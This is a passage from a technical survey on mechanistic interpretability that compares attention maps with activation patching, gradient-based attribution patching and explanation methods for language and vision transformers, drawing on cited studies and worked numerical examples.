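They can do this because earlier heads have already brought the information to the second "John". Some of these heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and others to the word after the first. Patching the outputs of these heads with altered position information caused at least 88% of the fall that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Changing only the name caused less than 8% of it. The attention map correctly shows which position the S-inhibition heads read, but not what the vector at that position contained.

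### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

The name movers were easy to interpret partly because GPT-2 small has few heads. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads. They prompted it with exam questions that had four answers labelled A to D, and the model had to give the letter of the correct one.

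Lieberum and colleagues chose components by their effect before looking at any attention pattern. For each head and feed-forward block, they calculated how much its output raised the logit of the correct letter compared with the average of the four letters. Over 128 questions, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks accounted for 80% of all the positive direct effects. They then patched all 45 components at once, using activations from a question with a different answer. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on that question's answer.

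Only then did they sort the heads by their attention, multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector. They found four rough groups:

- correct-letter heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer
- uniform heads, which spread their attention over all four letters
- single-letter heads, which attend mostly to one letter, whichever answer is right
- amplification heads, which attend to the last few tokens

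Someone looking for heads with sensible attention maps would have found the correct-letter heads but missed the other three groups, even though the heads in all four groups had large direct effects.

The correct-letter maps also do not show how the model chose the answer. In the prompt, the letter B comes before the text of answer B, and a decoder cannot attend forwards, so the position of B contains no information about the text it labels. Lieberum and colleagues traced much of the missing information to the query. Head 18 in layer 24 attends to the text of the correct answer and moves information from there to the last position, where the correct-letter heads use it to find the matching letter.

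This head had a much larger total effect than direct effect, because it works mainly through the correct-letter heads. The two components with the largest direct effects had total effects much smaller than their direct effects, and Lieberum and colleagues could not explain why. They suspect, but did not test, that later components weaken logits that are too strong, as the negative heads do in GPT-2 small.

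They tested whether the attention of the correct-letter heads affects the answer by patching only the heads' attention weights at the last position and leaving the value vectors unchanged. For questions labelled A to D, queries and keys compressed to three dimensions worked as well as the full versions. When they replaced the labels with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The match between query and key therefore depends partly on an answer's place in the list and partly on the familiar letters.

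### Three comparisons from 2026

The two circuits above come from language models. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small two-layer transformers on a number theory problem. Each input describes an elliptic curve by 128 numbers called Frobenius traces, at positions 1 to 128. The model predicts whether the curve's rank is 0, which means it has finitely many points with rational coordinates, or 1, which means it has infinitely many. It was right about 99% of the time.

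The traces at prime positions determine all the others, so a good model should rely mainly on the primes. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads did attend more to prime positions than to composite ones.

The maps were less reliable for identifying which primes mattered. Konda patched the residual stream at one position at a time, using 200 pairs of curves with different ranks. An effect of 1 means the patch recovered the whole difference between the two curves' outputs. The table compares the five largest effects, and the effect for position 11, with the attention of one first-layer head.

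| Position | Patching effect | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 11 received the most attention, but its patching effect was not among the ten largest. Position 31 had the largest patching effect, and three composite positions (9, 25 and 26) were also in the top ten, although all four received almost no attention.

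This comparison is weaker evidence against attention than it looks, because the attention column describes a single head, whereas a patch to the residual stream affects every head that reads the position. The patching order is also hard to reconcile with another of Konda's results. The input weights of the model's most informative neuron closely follow log(p)/p for each prime p, a weighting that mathematicians already use to estimate rank. That formula gives 11 about twice the weight of 31. Since all the patching effects are small, chance may have influenced their order.

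Konda also found that the attention heads directly accounted for less than 15% of the variation in the output, while the second layer's feed-forward network contributed far more. Attention still matters, because only attention can bring the traces to the classification token.

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. They compared each attention head's effect with how focused its attention was. They measured focus by entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the attention is on one position and 1 means it is spread evenly. The model's task was to predict a × b + c from the columns a, b and c.

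In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 were equally focused, with an entropy of 0.22. Ablating head 2 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as ablating any other head in any layer. Ablating head 0 had almost no effect, so focused attention alone does not make a head necessary.

Entropy was more informative in other layers. Head 2 was most focused in layer 6, where patching it also had the largest effect. On a second task with 50 columns, head 2 was also focused in layer 13, where patching again had a large effect. The choice of intervention matters here too, because ablation singled out head 2 on the first task, but the three heads had similar peak effects when Gupta and colleagues patched them (0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations). The study used only two artificial tasks, so these roles may not carry over to real tables.

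Attention focus identified the important layer in Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. They trained 45 tiny decoders, each with two layers and one head per layer, on groups of three tokens in random order. One token in each group stood for a cause and the other two for its effects. After seeing one or two tokens of a group, the model had to predict the next.

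In every model, one layer had sparse attention, concentrated on a few positions, and the other had diffuse attention. Mohammadpour and Franke patched each layer's attention output between sequences that required different predictions. Patching the sparse layer recovered as much of the difference as patching both layers, while patching only the diffuse layer recovered almost nothing. The sparse layer was the first in 31 models and the second in 14, so a reader would have to check each model's attention map to know which layer to study.

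The sparse layer's attention depends only on position, and it roughly averages the vectors of the two tokens seen so far. If both effects point to the same cause, their vectors reinforce each other, and if they disagree, the relevant parts cancel out. The model makes different predictions in these two cases even though the attention pattern is the same.

### Changing the attention itself

An experimenter can change the attention weights directly and see what happens, instead of comparing attention with a separate intervention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* reports such an experiment on four language models. The experimenters added a constant to the softmax scores of function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) in every head of every layer. At the strongest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16%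 to 24%. The experimenters then measured whether the models' use of context weakened less with distance.

| Model | Result of shifting attention to function tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant change |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant change |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Up to 5.0 points worse, from only two runs |

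Inserting new function tokens had a clearer effect. Adding commas at likely clause boundaries in GPT-2's input lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while adding the same number of random content words lowered it by 0.029. *Attention Degradation* concludes that function tokens help through what the network computes at their positions, not through the attention they receive. The difference could also come partly from location, because the content words were inserted at random places.

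The null results are weaker evidence than they seem. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average attention to a function token rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139, a small absolute increase. The experimenters confirmed the shift only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They also changed every head at once, so any benefit in one head could have cancelled harm in another.

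The same study also found that OPT-1.3B retrieved facts better than LLaMA-3.2-1B at a distance of 80 tokens, with success rates of 84.0% and 58.5%. Attention declined less with distance in OPT, so this is the result one would expect if the decline predicted retrieval. The study, however, treats it as evidence that the decline does not predict retrieval.

Changing attention in a few well-chosen heads can have a large effect. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium a list of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. Using path patching, they found heads that attend from the last position to the question, mainly to the object's name and the word "color". Blocking this attention cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%. The attention patterns of the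 heads found by path patching had correctly shown where the model got its information about the question.

### Weighting attention by patching effect

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, combined attention and patching in one score. They gave the model sequences of 29 numbers in which the differences between neighbours eventually repeat. One sequence contains 411, 417, 409 early on and ends with 444, 450. The last step is +6, and the earlier +6 step, from 411 to 417, came before a step of −8, so the next number should be 450 − 8 = 442.

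For each head, Chowdhury and colleagues patched its output at the last position into a run on a sequence of identical numbers and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They multiplied this effect by the head's attention to each position and by the length of the value vector there. If the value vectors have length 1, an attention weight of 0.5 adds 0.10 to a position's score through a head with an effect of 0.20, but only 0.005 through a head with an effect of 0.01.

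When the scores were averaged over 100 sequences that the model had completed correctly, the five highest-scoring positions all had a plausible role in the calculation. In the example, two of these positions hold 450 and 444, which give the last difference. Another two hold 417 and 409, which give the earlier match and the step that followed it. The fifth holds the number where the repetition begins. But the score uses only the lengths of the value vectors, so it can't show whether a head took a difference, a number or a position from 409.

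To separate the effect of attention from that of the value vectors, Chowdhury and colleagues swapped the keys of 417 and 409 and left their value vectors in place. If attention alone determined which difference the model used, it should now add 6 and answer 456. The probability of 456 rose and that of 442 fell, but 442 remained more likely. They infer that the value vector at 409 also contains information marking it as the right difference to use. A simpler explanation may be that the two positions, which had similar importance scores, also received similar attention, in which case swapping their keys would have changed the weights only slightly.

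### Four reasons for a mismatch

An attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from and in what proportions, but not what the head writes or whether later components use that output. The cases above suggest three reasons why a pattern and a patching effect can differ. Attention sinks are a fourth, and each reason requires a different check.

| Reason | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
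| Value content | Heads 9.9 and 10.7 both attend to "Mary", but one raises its logit and the other lowers it | Measure how the head's output changes the answer's logit |
| Redundancy | Removing all three name movers costs only 5% | Remove the backup heads too, or hold the other heads fixed |
| Information already moved | The second "John" carries the location of the first | Patch the earlier heads that write to that position |
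| Sinks | Head 5.8 attends mostly to the start of the text | Remove the content of the sink and of the fainter positions separately |

Head 5.8 belongs to the group of heads in GPT-2 small that detect the repeated name. Apart from the start token, it attends most to the word after the first "John", but with a weight below 0.1, so it would look inactive on a heat map. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the circuit, with the negative heads already removed, the logit difference fell from 4.07 to 3.83, so the useful content presumably comes from tokens with low attention weights.

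In TabPFN, head 0 may have had no effect because its values carried no useful information, or because another head supplied the same information. Ablating one head at a time cannot distinguish these explanations, and removing heads 0 and 2 together would be a better test. Entropy also doesn't show which columns a head attends to, so two heads with the same entropy may attend to entirely different ones.

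For the number-theory model, the next step would be to separately patch what each head takes from position 11 and from position 31. If the head that attends most to 11 writes little from there, the reason is value content. If it writes a lot but patching hardly changes the output, other positions or heads may be supplying the same information.

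## Gradient estimates of what attention heads do

Patching the 5,120 heads of a model like Chinchilla one at a time takes more than 5,000 forward passes for each pair of prompts. Smaller components are too numerous to patch this way. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches.

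### From a patch to a gradient

Let a be a component's activation in the original run, a′ its activation in the altered run and m the output metric, such as a logit difference. Patching a′ into the original run changes the metric by m(a′) − m(a). If the metric followed a straight line between the two activations, this change would equal the distance times the slope:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

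For example, if a head's output changes from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

A forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component. A backward pass through the original run then gives all the gradients. Each estimate needs only a dot product after that, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for any number of components.

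Attention times gradient is the special case where a is an attention weight and a′ is zero, so the estimated fall in the output is the weight times its gradient.

### Where the straight line fails

Suppose a head attends to two positions with values 1 and 0, and its output is the metric. The scores before the softmax are 8 and 0, so the weight on the first position is 0.9997. Patching in the first position's key from an altered prompt changes its score from 8 to 0, which lowers both the weight and the output by 0.4997, to 0.5.

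The slope of a softmax weight α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is only 0.000335 here. Multiplying this by the score's change of 8 gives an estimated fall of 0.0027, about half a percent of the actual fall. The estimate would miss a key that controls half of the head's attention. The brightest cells on an attention map are the most prone to this error, because the softmax is nearly flat when a weight is close to 1.

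Kramár and colleagues fix this with a method called AtP*. For each patched query or key, they recompute the softmax and multiply the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, the weights change by −0.4997 and +0.4997 and their gradients are 1 and 0, so the estimate is exact. In a full network, the later layers still add error. The fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

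AtP* also corrects for cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 0.01 and the component looks irrelevant. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A component whose effects cancel in one estimate will usually have a larger value in another.

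Kramár and colleagues measured how much computation each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest patching effects in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching did better than all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets of components, and most of the further improvement for attention came from recomputing the softmax. They worry more about false negatives than false positives, because researchers can check the top candidates by patching them but will not check components they have ruled out using the estimate. Patching random groups of the ruled-out components gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

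Another remedy, borrowed from integrated gradients, averages the slope between the two runs. In the two-position example, the slopes at scores of 7.2, 5.6, 4, 2.4 and 0.8 average 0.0624. Multiplying by 8 gives a fall of 0.4996, almost exactly right. With only one step, the result depends on where the slope is taken. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) explains that ordinary attribution patching takes its gradient at the original input, while a widely used one-step path version takes it at the altered input. In the example, the slope at the altered input is 0.25, which gives an estimated fall of 2, although the output cannot fall by more than 1.

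### Agreement with real patching in a large model

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching on the heads of Llama-3.1-70B. After three solved examples, the model had to complete an abstract pattern such as AAABAAA, where the next letter is B. The researchers scrambled the patterns in the prompt, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

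Across the heads, the estimated and real effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a Spearman rank correlation of only 0.60. The two methods still shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. An invented example with six heads shows how these results can occur together.

| Head | Real effect | Estimated effect | Real rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
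| A | 10 | 9.8 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.03 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 0 | 0.03 | 6 | 3 |

The Pearson correlation is above 0.999 because it depends almost entirely on the two large effects. The Spearman correlation is only 0.43 because it weights the reversed order of the four tiny effects as heavily as the order of A and B. Both methods give the same top two. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, so if most of them have effects near zero, small errors can reorder much of the ranking without changing the top.

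The estimates are therefore good for finding the most important heads, but the difference between the 2,000th and the 3,000th head means little. The test also favoured the estimates, because Pinier and colleagues patched head outputs. These come after the head's own softmax, so a saturated weight in that head could not make the estimate miss the head's effect. The effects of patching queries and keys would be harder to estimate.

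### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Finding a circuit requires choosing a set of components that work together, which is a stricter test than matching individual effects. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for this, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers the indirect object task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method ranks the model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones, patches everything else with activations from an altered prompt and measures the logit difference m:

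faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

It repeats this for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One summary score is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer. The other is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better because it means the circuits behave more like the full model. The table gives the second score for some of the methods.

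| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen 0.5B | Indirect object, Llama 8B | Multiple choice, Qwen 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
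| The same, gradients averaged along a path between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Real patching, connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |

Averaging gradients along a path between the two inputs did best overall. Real patching was too slow for the larger models, and on Qwen it did much worse than the gradient estimates of it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they had to run it on fewer examples. Real patching and attribution patching both assess each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

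The benchmark did not test attention weights. The closest method it tested was information flow routes, which keeps a connection if one component's output vector closely resembles the next one's input, but doesn't measure the connection's effect on the answer. Its weak results suggest that tracing information flow is a poor substitute for measuring that effect. But the benchmark scores circuits by patching, which favours methods that estimate patching effects. When Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit, information flow routes and path-averaged gradients were equally good at distinguishing real connections from others (both scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect).

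*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked well in a competition on the benchmark.

### Learning the ranking

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the ranking of components directly. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and converts the components' scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with a weight of 0.8 keeps 80% of its own activation and takes 20% from the altered run. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because k varies during training, the resulting single ranking should work for circuits of any size.

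After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores match a centred version of integrated gradients. Further training lets the scores account for how components act together, which a single estimate per component cannot do.

Matryoshka attribution leads the benchmark's official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve, and a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does. They can do this by leaving out components that work against that answer, such as the negative heads in GPT-2 small. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and depends mostly on large circuits. On their own measure, which gives higher scores to small circuits that still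 prefer the right answer, their method beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of component.

In rankings of whole components, the weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka attribution about feed-forward blocks but not about attention heads. A gradient that takes little compute may therefore rank heads nearly as well as a trained score.

### Forcing heads to attend to a cue

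*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to predict the effect of changing a head's attention. The correct German translation of "it" depends on the gender of the German noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. Maka and colleagues forced one head at a time to put 99% of its attention on a cue to that gender and measured how often the model then preferred the correct pronoun. Testing all 384 heads of EuroLLM 1.7B on ten relations between words took 3,840 evaluations.

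Their shortcut computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the attention weight on the cue, averaged over the dataset. The loss is the gap between the probabilities of the best wrong pronoun and the correct one, counted only when the model is wrong. They checked how well this gradient ranked the combinations of head and relation that improved accuracy by more than chance. With five sentences of context, the average precision was 0.54, where 1 would mean that all the helpful combinations came first. It was only 0.005 with the usual training loss, which considers just the correct word's probability, so the gradient was useful only when the loss compared the correct pronoun with the wrong ones.

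Testing only the top 3% of combinations cut computation by more than 96%. For the larger EuroLLM 9B, this reduced an estimated 5,824 hours of GPU time to 175.

A head's average attention to the cue did not reliably predict the head's effect. The table gives rank correlations with the change in accuracy for EuroLLM 1.7B given five sentences of context.

| Combinations of head and relation | Average attention | Gradient |
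|---|---|---|
| All | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Forcing attention raised accuracy | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| Forcing attention did not raise accuracy | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The gradient does better than attention here only on the helpful combinations, which it was designed to find. Attention does slightly better on the rest, perhaps because forcing a head to attend where it already attends changes little. With one sentence of context, the gradient also did better over all combinations, by 0.33 to 0.07.

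Some heads attended strongly to a relevant word without affecting the choice of pronoun. One head in layer 14 linked the German pronoun to the English one, but setting that attention anywhere from 1% to 99% made no significant difference. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads supply the same information.

### Choosing between a gradient and an attention pattern

Gradients approximate patching better than attention weights do when the aim is to find which heads affect a particular output. Pinier and colleagues found that many heads in Llama-3.1-70B attend to the symbol that appears only once in a pattern, which is often the answer. Removing the 800 heads that did this most clearly lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. Removing the 125 heads with the largest patching effects lowered it below the 25% expected from guessing.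 In 16 other models, Pinier and colleagues instead ranked heads by attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of patching effects, and found the same contrast. The high-ranking heads also tended to attend to the unique symbol when it was the answer, so the attention pattern could not distinguish them from heads that had little effect.

The gradient is most reliable for small components and for averages over many examples. Maka and colleagues found that the gradient for a single sentence could change sign as they raised the attention weight, although the average over the dataset changed steadily. Kramár and colleagues are less confident about estimates for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change and the straight-line estimate is more likely to fail. For queries and keys, they recommend recomputing the softmax.

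Attention patterns are still useful after this screening because an estimate for a head's whole output does not show which positions the head attended to. Neither method solves the problem of backup heads, since an accurate gradient estimate will be as small as the real patching effect.

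## How rankings change with architecture and task

The ranking of explanation methods can change from one model to another. AttnLRP was the best of five methods at finding a verb's subject in Llama-3, but ALTI-Logit did better in GPT-2. Attention's word-alignment errors also differed between recurrent, convolutional and Transformer translation models. To explain such differences, researchers need to change one factor and hold the rest fixed, which few studies manage completely.

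### One text or two

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that the 2019 dispute depended on the task. Most of the early tests used classification of single texts. Vashishth and colleagues trained recurrent networks on single texts, pairs of texts and translation, and replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for translation, which has its own quality score.

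| Task | Learned weights | Change with equal weights in training and testing | Change with equal weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

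Their explanation starts from how the network scores a word before the softmax. If hᵢ is the vector of word i, and W, b and c are fixed after training, the two kinds of score are

single text: c · tanh(Whᵢ + b)

pair of texts: c · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

where q summarises the second text. With a single text, the score depends only on the word's own vector. Vashishth and colleagues compare this to a gate, a learned filter that lets some words through more strongly than others. With a pair, a name can get a large weight when the question is "who" and a small one when it is "when". They conclude that single-text weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

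The results don't fully support that conclusion. A gate can still determine which words a classifier relies on, and the trained review classifiers lost 6.3 points when they had to use equal weights. Training with equal weights shows that the task doesn't require attention, but not that a network trained with attention ignores it.

The large losses on pairs also have a simpler cause. In the network that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first text's vectors, so the second text can affect the answer only through the weights. When the weights are all equal, the second text has no effect, and accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among the three labels would give. The network needs attention for this task, but this does not show that the word with the largest weight matters most. Jain and Wallace's task of answering questions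 about CNN articles also involved two texts, and the rank correlation between attention and leave-one-out effects was only 0.16.

The argument does not carry over directly to transformers, where the query comes from the input even when there is only one text. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared DistilBERT with a recurrent network like Jain and Wallace's, using both single texts and pairs. The recurrent network encodes the two texts of a pair separately, while DistilBERT reads them as one sequence joined by a separator token. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), which used the same software, reports that attention generally correlated weakly with attribution methods, and that methods agreed less in DistilBERT than in the recurrent network. Some attribution methods agreed strongly with one another, especially on single texts, but little can be inferred about attention from that agreement.

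These comparisons do not test the proposed mechanism, because they measure agreement between methods and the tasks differ in more than the number of texts. A more direct test would train one transformer to answer a single fixed question about a set of passages, and another to answer varying questions about the same passages. If the mechanism matters in transformers, attention should predict erasure effects better in the second model.

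### Thirteen methods on eight image networks

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. One classifier, ResNet-50, is convolutional. ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer in which every image patch can attend to every other. The remaining six change this design:

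- Swin-B limits attention to small windows.
- PVT-v2 reduces the number of keys and values.
- MaxViT-S alternates between local blocks and a sparse grid.
- MobileViT-v2 combines attention with convolutions.
- EfficientViT, in two sizes, uses linear attention, which has no softmax.

The methods include six based on gradients, two versions of Grad-CAM, rollout, AttnLRP and three that hide parts of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each of a layer's feature maps and uses these averages to weight the maps. RISE, one of the methods that hide parts of the image, applies thousands of random masks and averages them, weighting each mask by the class score the model gives the masked image.

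Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by how often the highest-scored pixel fell inside a box drawn around the object. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. The correlation was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box for 98% of images on ResNet-50, 93% on ViT-B/16 and 55% on the larger EfficientViT, compared with 61% for a random point on the latter. EfficientViT's last feature map varied much less from place to place than Swin's, which gives Grad-CAM less spatial variation to use. The networks also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so some of the differences may come from size.

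The 0.35 figure does not include attention scores, because rollout needs a classification token that attends to the whole image, and only ViT-B/16 has one among these networks.

A method's rank can also fall because the new network lacks the part the method modifies. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compared 11 methods on ImageNet. Guided backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass through the ReLU activation function, had the best average rank on ResNet-50 (3.83) and the worst on ViT-Base (8.67). Standard vision transformers use GELU instead, so the method has nothing to change. Its deletion and insertion scores on ViT-Base match those of plain gradients to three decimal places.

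### Stable but uninformative maps

The next table gives some of Nishankar and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map when slight noise is added to the image, so lower values mean greater stability. Concentration is 0 when every pixel has the same score. Both faithfulness measures compare the pixel scores with the changes in output when groups of pixels are hidden.

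| Method | Sensitivity | Concentration | Peak inside the box | Faithfulness estimate | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.090 | 0.126 | 64% | −0.120 | −0.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.110 | 0.650 | 64% | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Gradient times input | 3.291 | 0.677 | 64% | −0.083 | −0.019 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | 0.406 | 85% | −0.034 | −0.004 |
| AttnLRP | 0.926 | 0.692 | 83% | −0.025 | −0.009 |
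| Grad-CAM | 1.939 | 0.706 | 93% | 0.013 | −0.001 |
| RISE | 0.186 | 0.023 | 73% | 0.089 | −0.006 |

Rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods, but its maps were nearly flat, and their peaks landed inside the box hardly more often than a random point would. A map can be stable without reflecting the network's decision. If a method returned the same map for every photograph, bright in the middle and dark at the edges, noise would never change the map, so its sensitivity would be 0, the best possible score. The peak would also often land inside the box, because the objects are mostly large and central.

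However, small differences between pixel values in a flat map can still put the pixels in a useful order. RISE's maps were even flatter than rollout's, yet RISE had the highest faithfulness estimate on this network.

Rollout's faithfulness correlation of −0.023 is weak evidence against it, since integrated gradients scored only 0.012 and no method on any network scored above 0.085. For each image, the test hid 20 random sets of 224 pixels, each less than half a percent of the picture. A correlation computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for individual images varied by about that much. The measure showed no significant differences among the 11 methods that ran on all eight networks (p = 0.57). The faithfulness estimate did somewhat better, and rollout came last on it, but the differences between methods were not significant after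 correction for multiple tests.

Deleting whole patches separates the methods more clearly. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025) removed the highest-ranked patches first and measured the loss of accuracy. A higher test score means a larger loss, so the method found patches that mattered more.

| Method | ViT-L | EVA2-S | BEiT2-L | FlexiViT-L | CLIP-H | DeiT3-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
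| Random order | 29.5 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| Raw attention | 39.1 | 50.8 | 29.5 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 52.0 |
| Rollout | 31.4 | 41.1 | 19.7 | 23.2 | 41.3 | 31.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.9 | 34.8 | 23.2 | 22.3 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| AttnLRP | 41.8 | 63.5 | 37.7 | 21.8 | 46.7 | 40.7 |

Raw attention beat rollout and integrated gradients on all six transformers. Rollout beat integrated gradients on three and lost to it on the other three. Its lead over a random order ranged from 1.4 to 19.9 points. AttnLRP beat raw attention on four of the six but was far behind it on FlexiViT-L. These transformers differ in training and size as well as design.

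Mehri and colleagues also tested one architecture, ViT-B, on four sets of images. Raw attention beat rollout on all four and integrated gradients on three. The exception was ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, where integrated gradients scored higher, 66.6 to 65.9.

### Scores that depend on the class

If a photograph contains a zebra and an elephant, rollout gives the same map for both animals. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, observed that many explanation methods for images also give the same map for every class in practice. Their alternative starts from the score of the chosen class and passes relevance back through the layers, combining it with the gradients of the attention weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the method also accounts for residual connections and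 outperformed attention-only baselines on images and on a text classification task.

Class dependence should matter most when an image shows more than one class. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) ran a version of You and colleagues' separation test on image patches, where higher scores are better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.34. The gap was much wider on two sets of images showing two classes each, where rollout scored 0.15 and 0.18 and relevance propagation scored 0.40 on both. Class dependence would explain the wider gap, but the image sets and the two methods also differ in other ways.

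Gradients do depend on the class, but multiplication inside a transformer distorts them. Gradient-times-input scores can add up to twice the output, as in Sarpong and Commey's product of two features. Mehri and colleagues prove that this doubling occurs whenever a network multiplies two branches whose scores would each add up correctly on their own. When the network divides one such branch by another, the scores add up to zero.

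LibraGrad, by Mehri and colleagues, corrects the gradients without changing the network's predictions. Like Ali and colleagues' method, it treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants. It also treats the gate inside activation functions such as GELU as a constant. Where a network multiplies two feed-forward branches, LibraGrad halves the gradient through each to remove the doubling.

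The correction raised the average deletion-test score of FullGrad+, a method that adds up gradient times input over all the layers and their bias terms, from 40.6 to 64.2 over seven transformers. On EVA2-S, the score rose from 48.0 to 71.7 with the full correction. It reached only 49.9 without the correction for layer normalisation and 65.2 without the one for attention, so normalisation was the larger problem in that network.

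There is less evidence that the correction helps to separate classes. Mehri and colleagues show photographs in which the corrected map highlights the zebra or the elephant, depending on which class is requested. On FunnyBirds, a synthetic benchmark, the score for sensitivity to the target class rose from 84.3 to 97.1.

### Closeness to the model's own mechanism

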